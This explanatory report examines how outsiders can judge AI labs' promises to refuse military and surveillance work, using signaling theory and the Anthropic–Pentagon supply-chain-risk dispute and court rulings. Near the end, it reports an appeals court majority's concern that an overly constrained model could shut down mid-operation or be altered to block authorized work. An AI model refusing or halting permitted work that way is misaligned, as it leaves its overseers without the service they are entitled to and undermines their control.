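# How outsiders can verify an AI lab's stated refusals to serve military or surveillance uses

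## What have AI labs said they will refuse, and to whom?

Several AI labs have publicly promised to keep their models out of certain military and surveillance work. The promises most often concern mass surveillance of a country's own residents and weapons that select and strike targets with no person involved. These labs also sell to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which run some of the models on classified networks, where few people can check whether a lab is keeping its promises.

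Sometimes an AI lab itself does not know whether the military used its model in an operation, and a reporter or member of Congress without the classified file has far less information. On January 3, 2026, US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude, a model made by the American lab Anthropic, which reached the military through the defense contractor Palantir. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude, and that the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic disputes that it meant to signal disapproval of any operation. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that when Bloomberg later asked Anthropic's chief executive,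 Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Oxford researcher Brianna Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Pentagon at first accepted Anthropic's restrictions. In January 2026 it changed course and ordered its officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract within 180 days. The clause, also written "all lawful purposes", lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to drop two of its prohibitions, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security.

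A stated refusal is a lab's public promise not to serve certain military or surveillance uses. An outsider is anyone without privileged access to the lab or its customer, such as a journalist or an investor. To assess a stated refusal, an outsider needs to find out whether the lab is sincere, whether it has the right to stop a customer who uses its technology in a way it has ruled out and the means to notice, and whether it keeps the promise in practice. Answering one of these questions helps little with the others. A sincere lab may have signed away its right to object, and a lab with strong contractual rights may not want to use them. A promise can also go unbroken for years because no customer has yet wanted the forbidden use.

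### Four ways to refuse

Most stated refusals start in a usage policy, the lab's published rules on what customers may do with its models. The policy binds users because the lab writes it into its terms of service or model license, and the lab can restrict or close the account of anyone who breaks it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found that only seven explicitly named weapons and only seven named surveillance. Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies.

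A contract clause can override a lab's published policy for one customer, making the rules stricter or looser. Labs also sell through cloud providers and contractors such as Palantir, which have their own contracts. Klyman could not establish how far such agreements alter the published rules.

A lab can also build the refusal into the product by training the model to decline certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. Together these measures make up the safety stack. In a reply on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes "policy-level restrictions" on users from "model-level safeguards". A safeguard works even on customers who have never read the policy, but only while the model they receive has it in place. *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Google's deal requires the company to help modify its filters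 at the government's request.

Finally, a lab can decline to sell. Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue when it stopped serving firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Declining to sell is the cleanest form of refusal, since a customer without the model cannot misuse it, but outsiders can easily miss it. The public learned of Google's withdrawal only when Bloomberg reported it about two months later, just as Google was extending its Gemini models to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

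Google turned down one weapons project but accepted broad terms on everything else, so asking only whether a lab "works with the military" can be misleading. Forms of refusal also differ in strength, and the labs know it. When OpenAI defended its own Pentagon agreement in early 2026, it complained that other labs had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. The criticism is sound, even though OpenAI had a deal to defend, because a private contract can undo a usage policy more easily than any other form of refusal.

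### How the wording has changed

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses outright. OpenAI then dropped the phrase. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has an entry for January 10, 2024, which describes the new text as "clearer" and more specific to each service but does not reveal that a ban was removed. eeDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes 'Military and Warfare' Usage Ban Wording* quotes a spokesperson who told Engadget that the old wording had left it unclear whether OpenAI could do work such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company still forbade weapons development and harm to people. The explanation is plausible, but the change loosened the policy by replacing a ban on a whole field of work with bans on particular acts.

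OpenAI has since begun requiring approval for some uses. The late-2025 version of its *Usage policies* required customers to get the company's approval for "national security or intelligence purposes", and the version in force since November 20, 2026 extends the requirement to law enforcement. The current version also bars "weapons development, procurement, or use" and lets OpenAI grant chosen partners case-by-case exceptions. The rule for the general public is therefore a poor guide to what an approved agency may do, and much depends on who decides. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Zier, a Pentagon veteran, now leads the company's limits on military use.

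In 2018 Google published a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people and technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The list left room for surveillance within those norms, and Google said in the same post that it would keep working with militaries in areas including cybersecurity, training and recruitment. Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that this was a few weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration.

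Google's *AI Principles* have replaced these prohibitions with "appropriate human oversight" and a commitment to align with user goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that Google had abandoned explicit prohibitions and had not explained how it would honor human rights instead. The objection is strong where verification is concerned, because an outsider can check a company's conduct against a list of forbidden products but not against the word "appropriate." Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which applies to its users, does not restore the prohibitions. It bars users from tracking or monitoring people without consent, but it has no clause on weapons or military work, and Google may make exceptions where it finds that public benefits outweigh the harms.

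Anthropic kept its prohibitions but made exceptions for government customers. In its *Usage Policy* (2024), the company reserved the right to agree different terms with them. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes early exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns, while the bans on weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. The permitted uses had expanded considerably by February 2026, when Amodei listed operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude and insisted on excluding only mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

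Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* differs greatly from its terms for the Pentagon. The policy's current version, which took effect on November 12, 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, forbids users to develop weapons or software for targeting and fire control, and also forbids "battlefield management." The policy lets Anthropic tailor these restrictions for a government customer if Anthropic judges the contract and safeguards adequate.

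### The other labs

xAI, which now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, has the least to break. SpaceXSI (2026) forbids espionage, weapons of mass destruction and high-stakes automated decisions about people, and has no general ban on conventional weapons, military work or surveillance. SpaceX is also among the eight companies that agreed to put their technology on classified Pentagon networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

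Meta's strictest terms cover its Llama models, which anyone can download. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits military, warfare and espionage uses. But in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and for contractors including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, according to Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*. Other government bodies can ask for permission case by case. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* states that the company cannot see what people do with a downloaded model, so the license is its only safeguard against an army that uses Llama without asking.

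The French lab Mistral supplies its country's military, as RTÉ reports, although Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* prohibits content related to "weapons development, military and warfare". Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) suggest one possible explanation. They require customers to follow the usage policy when they use the products on Mistral's own infrastructure, and an army may well run the models on its own. If Mistral refuses anyone, it does so when choosing its customers, judging by what its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told AFP in a report that SpaceWar carried in May 2026. He said that Mistral's responsibility is to choose whom it works with, and that the customer keeps "total sovereignty over weapons operation".

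Chinese labs also restrict how their models can be used. Klyman found such terms at DeepSeek and Baidu in April 2024, though either company may have revised them since. Chinese regulatory guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including subverting state power and endangering national security. Rules like these protect the state from users but don't promise to withhold anything from the state, so an outsider should not count them as a stated refusal.

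### What the promises leave out

These commitments offer little protection to people abroad. Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's Pentagon agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals, a practice that has worried US allies since Edward Snowden's disclosures about American intelligence collection. The omission is deliberate. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships, published in July 2026, define domestic mass surveillance as a government's surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. That definition covers a foreign student in Ohio but not the student's parents overseas.

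Even within the United States, the phrase is hard to define. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" are at work on what the words "illegal surveillance of Americans" mean. Part of the difficulty is that the law developed around people reading records. After the Snowden disclosures, the US government defended its bulk collection of phone metadata (who called whom, when and for how long) by arguing that such data deserved less protection than the contents of calls. A model can infer far more from the same records than a team of analysts could. According to Amodei, the government can already lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of any person's life.

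Amodei considers government purchases of bulk personal data to be mass surveillance. OpenAI's principles rule out "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, but a government lawyer could argue that a lawful purchase is authorized. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, defines mass surveillance most broadly, saying that asking an AI to look at any mass collection of data qualifies by simple definition. By his definition, a lab that sells bulk intelligence analysis has probably already broken its promise, though under the lawyer's reading it may never do so.

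Labs can also disagree about which weapons are "fully autonomous". Suppose an officer sends drones over a marked area for two hours to attack armored vehicles, and the drones choose which vehicles to hit. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose and attack their targets automatically, with no person in the loop at all. These drones would seem to meet that definition once launched. OpenAI says appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and the other constraints. The officer has arguably done that, so two labs could both promise to stay out of autonomous weapons and give opposite answers about these drones.

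Neither definition covers a system that draws up targets for a person to approve. The Israeli military's Lavender and Gospel systems reportedly used AI to generate very long target lists, which went to a human operator before any strike. Asaro worries that this automates targeting while technically complying with the rule, and that nobody knows how closely the operator examines each name. OpenAI partly acknowledges the problem. It wants human judgment to be "meaningful in practice", warns that reviewers may simply defer to the machine, and promises heightened scrutiny of targeting systems, but it does not exclude those systems or offensive operations. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". If officers approved each target, that use would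 not breach a promise about fully autonomous weapons.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not promised to refuse all military uses. Their red lines do not exclude routine work such as supply planning, simulation or paperwork, and the July 2025 contracts covered uses from "warfighting" to logistics and military intelligence. A lab can keep the exact terms of its promise while its model contributes to nearly every step that leads up to a strike.

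### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon holds that the law should set the limits on military use of AI and that vendors should not add their own. A senior official told Axios that there was considerable gray area around Anthropic's restrictions and that it was unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with a company. The case for this position is that governments answer to voters and courts, while a lab answers mainly to its owners, and that a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier's legal department. The labs accept much of this. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. OpenAI, in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), would leave many of the most consequential questions to the democratic process.

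The case for limits set by vendors starts with the gaps in that law. Amodei argues that some mass surveillance is legal only because legislation has not caught up with AI, and that today's models are too unreliable to run a weapon alone. His company builds such models, which gives him some authority on the second point. *All Lawful Use*, a study of the relevant national security law on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that the rules on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of them whenever it likes. Rosen gives the example of Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on testing autonomous weapons, which is the Pentagon's internal policy and not a statute. An "all lawful purposes" standard constrains a customer very little when the customer writes the rules, and the vendors have the better argument on this point.

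Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, wants independent assessment. She told The Intercept that letting labs judge the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes". Rosen argues that contracts can't replace governance, and notes that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards in haste, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on legislators to write the limits into the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027, and OpenAI says it also supports legislation on the riskiest uses. A statute would bind every supplier and outlast any one contract. Where Congress has not acted, the limits are those the Pentagon sets for itself and those a lab can negotiate and is willing to defend.

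## When does a promise to refuse tell an outsider anything?

How far a lab will go to defend a limit depends partly on how much it values the limit, which an outsider cannot see. Two labs can publish identical promises to keep their models out of domestic mass surveillance, even if one values the restriction enough to lose money over it and the other would drop it for a large enough contract.

Economists and political scientists have studied this problem, under the name signaling theory, since at least the 1970s. They call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. A costly signal is a statement or act that an insincere speaker would lose too much by imitating.

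### How much should a statement change an outsider's mind?

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the lab is keeping its word than if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, an outsider multiplies their earlier odds that the lab is keeping its word by this ratio to get the new odds. The numbers that follow are illustrative and assume that sincere labs keep their word and insincere labs do not.

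Suppose an outsider thinks it 50% likely that a lab is sincere. The lab then publishes a statement against mass surveillance, as 95% of sincere labs and 90% of insincere ones would. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, and the outsider's belief rises to 51%. Now suppose instead that the lab gives up a contract because the customer wanted surveillance work, and that 80% of sincere labs would do this but only 10% of insincere ones. The ratio is 8, and belief rises to 89%:

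P(sincere | contract given up) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.89

A skeptic who started at 20% would reach 67% after the lost contract but only 21% after the statement. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argues that explicit commitments to behave ethically cannot signal ethical intent on their own, because they don't reliably accompany ethical conduct. The statement's ratio of 1.06 is close to that conclusion, since a ratio of 1 would leave the skeptic at 20%.

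By the same arithmetic, silence is more informative than the statement. Only 5% of sincere labs would publish nothing, against 10% of insincere ones, so an outsider who finds no statement should lower their estimate that the lab is sincere from 50% to 33%. Repeating the statement adds almost no evidence. Someone who treated ten similar blog posts as independent evidence would raise their estimate to 63%, but a lab willing to publish the first one insincerely would publish the other nine as well.

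### Why the cost has to differ between labs

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explained how an act can sort people whom an employer cannot otherwise tell apart. In the model, the employer sees applicants' education but not their productivity. Less productive workers produce 1 and more productive workers produce 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

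Less productive workers skip the education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and more productive workers get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when the threshold *y\** is between 1 and 2. At a threshold of 1.5, a less productive worker who studied would end up with 0.5 and a more productive worker with 1.25, while either would get 1 without studying. The employer can then identify the more productive workers by their diplomas, even if they learned nothing useful. If education were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

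Likewise, a refusal distinguishes a sincere lab from an insincere one if the insincere lab would lose more by refusing than it would gain from being believed, while the sincere lab would lose less. Suppose a surveillance contract would bring in $100 million of profit. The insincere lab would lose all of it by refusing. The sincere lab subtracts $70 million for the harm it expects to do and the staff who would resign, so it would lose only $30 million. If being believed is worth $60 million to either lab, in recruits and customers, only the sincere lab refuses. If it is worth $120 million, both refuse and an outsider learns nothing. If it is worth $20 million, neither refuses.

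An outsider who reads that a lab "walked away from $100 million" therefore also needs to know what the lab stood to gain and whether a lab with no scruples would have made the same choice. Real labs differ in more ways than these two do, so the Bayes example used 80% and 10% rather than 100% and zero.

Spence's employer learns how productive a worker is some time after hiring, and can then correct a mistaken belief about what a diploma means. But an outsider may never learn what an AI model did on a classified network, so a mistaken belief about which refusals are informative can last for years.

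### Revealing motives and binding conduct

Workers in Spence's model pay for their education whatever they do afterwards. A promise can also carry a penalty that applies only if the speaker breaks it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished these two kinds of signal for governments in a crisis. A government sinks costs when it mobilizes troops, because it has spent the money whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that its own citizens would punish it for abandoning. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though the ability to do so raises the risk of war.

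Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between signaling and commitment, which earlier scholars had often confused. A sunk cost can reveal what a lab wants, while tied hands change the lab's incentives, whatever it wants. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts Fearon's model to a state that promises not to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain, even an aggressive state keeps it, so rivals can rely on the promise without being able to tell whether the state is aggressive or restrained. A legislator who cares only whether the surveillance happens should therefore prefer a large penalty to proof of good character, provided that someone would detect a breach.

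Sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint in the same model. The aggressive state gains more from being trusted than the restrained state does, so it will match any sunk cost and break its promise later. A lab could do something similar by turning down a modest surveillance contract to gain trust, then accepting a much larger one three years later. The comparison is loose because Patell and Guest assume a state so powerful that nobody can punish it afterwards, whereas customers, staff and the courts can still punish a lab.

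Many real acts combine both kinds of cost. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) points out that mobilizing troops costs money immediately and raises the chance of winning a war, and shows that governments can bluff when an act does both. Fearon had already noted that the logic against bluffing fails in some real cases. An expensive refusal makes it less likely that a lab is bluffing but can't rule it out.

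### Four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) extended Fearon's two mechanisms to four by asking when the cost is incurred and whether the final cost depends on the sender keeping its word. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender would lose something by backing down. That definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, since the sender bears sunk costs whether or not it backs down.

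A lab makes a refusal harder to abandon by publishing it in terms precise enough that reporters could recognize a breach and employees would resign over it. The lab faces a penalty only if it breaks the promise. It could increase that penalty by giving its commercial customers the right to cancel their contracts after a breach.

When a lab turns down a contract, the lost profit is a sunk cost, because accepting similar work later does not recover it. For example, Google withdrew from the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm contest, though it gave up only a chance at a share of that money. Anthropic gave a figure for the revenue it lost by dropping firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, but the lost profit would have been smaller.

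Installment costs fall due after a promise is made, whether or not the lab keeps it. A lab that refuses surveillance work and promises to check its government customers will have to pay reviewers and run monitoring software every year. Quek observes that the sender of a signal may be able to stop paying, in which case the signal also needs tied hands, meaning a penalty for breaking the promise. Announcing a review team costs very little at first, so an outsider should check whether the team still has staff two years later.

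A reducible cost is one that the lab pays up front and recovers, in part or in full, by keeping its word. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. A lab could likewise deposit $50 million with a trustee, who would return the money after five years unless an arbitrator found that the lab had served a use it had ruled out. This would give even an insincere lab a reason to keep its promise, as long as the forbidden work was worth less than the deposit. Patell and Guest concede that escrow is well outside the usual range of policy tools.

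### When cheap talk still informs

A statement can be informative even when the speaker faces no penalty for lying, if the speaker and the listener want some of the same things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a well-informed sender who can say anything without penalty to a receiver who then acts on it. The sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls into, and Crawford and Sobel found that, in one sense, these messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected a proof in the paper and confirmed the theorem.

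A simple version of the model helps explain why labs speak in broad terms. Each lab's true strictness is a score from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. A lab wants outsiders to think it is 0.1 stricter than it is, but no more, because seeming stricter still would lose it military customers. Outsiders cannot trust an exact score, since every lab would inflate its own, but they can trust a choice between two words. Labs above 0.3 call themselves strict, which outsiders take to mean 0.65, the average of that range. Labs below 0.3 call themselves flexible, which outsiders take to mean 0.15. A lab at exactly 0.3 would like to look like a 0.4, which is equally far from both averages, so no lab gains by using the other word. If labs wanted to look stricter by 0.25 or more, outsiders would have to ignore both words.

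Statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker can also be informative when they cover several issues or come from several speakers, according to research reviewed in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024). An outsider learns nothing from a lab that calls itself responsible about everything. Anthropic's narrower refusal is more believable because Anthropic also admits to intelligence and cyber work that some of its admirers dislike. The Pentagon had no interest in flattering Anthropic, so its complaints about the restrictions also suggest that the restrictions had some effect.

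Spence noted that someone who expects to return to the market may report accurately now in order to be believed later. He left reputation out of his job-market model because job seekers appear too rarely to build one. AI labs, by contrast, deal constantly with the same large customers and the same small pool of researchers. But a lab's concern for its reputation keeps it honest only if its lies come to light, and lies about classified work are easy to hide.

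A promise is also more informative when the lab faces a penalty for lying. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied senders with two channels, one with no penalty for lying and one with a penalty. Labs have both kinds of channel. An executive can make a loose promise on a podcast at almost no risk, but a false statement in a securities filing can lead to lawsuits. If a lab repeats a promise everywhere except in documents that carry legal liability, an outsider should give it less weight. When the penalty is very small, Kartik's model comes close to ordinary cheap talk. A vague promise is similar because nobody can prove that the lab broke it.

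*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with evidence that a sender can withhold but not falsify. The text of a signed contract is close to this kind of evidence. A lab that is free to publish a strong clause has good reason to, so not publishing it suggests that the clause is weak. The inference fails if secrecy rules or the customer forbid publication.

### Publicity, misreading and new managers

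Good publicity can offset what a lab loses by refusing. In Spence's framework, any side benefit of a signal, such as status, counts as part of its returns. In the earlier example, the insincere lab would lose $100 million by refusing and gain $60 million from being believed. Favorable attention worth another $50 million would make refusing profitable, so outsiders could no longer use the refusal to tell the two labs apart.

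Anthropic's critics make a version of this charge. Axios reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had accused the company of "fear-based marketing" over the tightly controlled release of its Mythos model. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says Anthropic had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". Altman sells a competing product, and neither remark shows that the attention was worth more to Anthropic than what it gave up. The objection is still sound in principle, and an outsider can partly answer it by looking for refusals that a lab did not advertise. Google's quiet exit from the drone contest, for example, is hard to explain as a bid for publicity, though Google may have had another private reason, such as a poor chance of winning.

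Audiences also misjudge signals. Quek ran experiments in 2017 with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. The signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to 10, and participants rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat. Their average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
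| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made a threat significantly more believable only when the country could recover the money by following through. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of participants who read about a costless threat still found it credible. The no-cost results are the most worrying for anyone who relies on first impressions, because the average rating of the four free threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek described the cost. That gap is larger than the increase a high cost produced in the tied-hands experiment. The participants were judging an imaginary country, so the figures do not transfer to labs, but readers of corporate promises may well be just as sensitive to wording.

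Rosenstock notes that different audiences can read the same act differently. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments and that some signals are unintentional. The Pentagon may have misread Anthropic's question about the Maduro raid as a deliberate message. An outsider who treats every act of a lab as deliberate signaling will make similar mistakes.

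The objection about future managers is the hardest to answer. A refusal can show what a lab's leaders want today, but those leaders may leave or change their minds. Patell and Guest call this problem "type shift" when it affects states. Suppose, again for illustration, that an outsider is 89% confident in a lab after it gives up a contract, and that each year there is a 10% chance that a sincere lab becomes insincere. With no new evidence, the outsider's confidence should fall to about 65% after three years. OpenAI and Google both removed earlier prohibitions, so the risk is real, although this does not show whether the people who wrote them were insincere.

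The temptation can also grow, which Patell and Guest call "power shift." A lab that turned down $200 million has shown little about how it would answer an offer of $20 billion. Tied hands remain more credible than sunk costs when managers change, because the penalty applies to whoever is in charge. But the penalty has to grow with the offers, and the managers must not be able to cancel it. Installment costs also offer some protection, because each installment gives the outsider new evidence.

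### Common statements and acts, from cheapest to costliest

The list below ranks a large lab's statements and acts by how much each would cost an insincere lab to copy. The order is approximate because giving up a small contract can cost less than several years of monitoring.

| Statement or act | What copying it costs an insincere lab | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| A general principle, such as "appropriate human oversight" | Almost nothing, because hardly any conduct would clearly breach it | None (cheap talk) |
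| A named prohibition in a usage policy that the lab can edit | Some embarrassment if reporters notice an edit or an exception | Weak tying of hands |
| A precise public promise from the chief executive, with terms defined | Staff, customers and reputation if a breach comes to light | Tying hands |
| The same promise in a published contract or securities filing | Lawsuits or loss of the contract, on top of the damage to its reputation | Stronger tying of hands |
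| Reviewers and monitoring for government customers | Salaries, computing and lost sales every year | Installment |
| A deposit that the lab forfeits if it breaks its promise | The use of the money for a time, and all of it after a proven breach | Reducible |
| Turning down a large contract | The profit from that contract | Sunk |
| Keeping a refusal while a government retaliates | The contract, other public business and possibly private customers | Sunk and installment |

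A more expensive act is not always more informative. If every lab has to pay a fee, an outsider can't use it to work out which labs are sincere, however large it is. An inexpensive act can be quite informative if insincere labs have a particular reason to avoid it. For example, an insincere lab may avoid publishing a clear definition of surveillance because the definition would rule out a contract it hopes to win.

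Retaliation is a demanding test of a lab's promise to refuse, because an insincere lab can stop its losses at any time by giving in. In March, Drew (2026) reported in *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD* that Anthropic had said it would sue over its designation as a supply chain risk. Whether this resistance distinguishes Anthropic from an insincere lab depends on how much it lost and what it gained in return.

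## What did refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic, and what does the cost show?

Before the dispute, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals in military work. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it was the first model the Pentagon brought onto its classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied largely on undisputed facts.

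### What each side asked for

By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed even offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare." Both limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

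Amodei then negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. The emails became public in court at the end of June. In them, Amodei repeated his public arguments about outdated surveillance law and unreliable weapons, and added that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He sent detailed proposals on January 15 and offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of "all lawful use cases." Constantin (2026) describes the dispute in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* as one over who decides how the military uses AI.

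Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their two red lines at a meeting on December 4, if the Pentagon called the company for permission in real time. He gave this account while defending the government's actions, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael is right about the offer, the red lines were less absolute than Amodei has publicly suggested.

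### From ultimatum to designation

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable," then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

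The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here." That week the Pentagon nevertheless ordered its units to remove Claude within 180 days, which ended Anthropic's lead in classified work.

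### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth based his determination on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two separate courts. Lin heard the challenge to the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and to the orders Trump and Hegseth posted online. She suspended all three on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, but rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his own powers.

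Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin found that the government had also violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin read it as aimed at covert acts rather than an open position in a negotiation. She also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, though the statute required him to. The government conceded that no law authorized his ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic.

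The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. On April 8 the court declined to suspend it. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

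The 2018 act covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, so the risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also worried that overly constrained models could shut down during an operation, and it rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

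Henderson would have limited the act to "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor counts as a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

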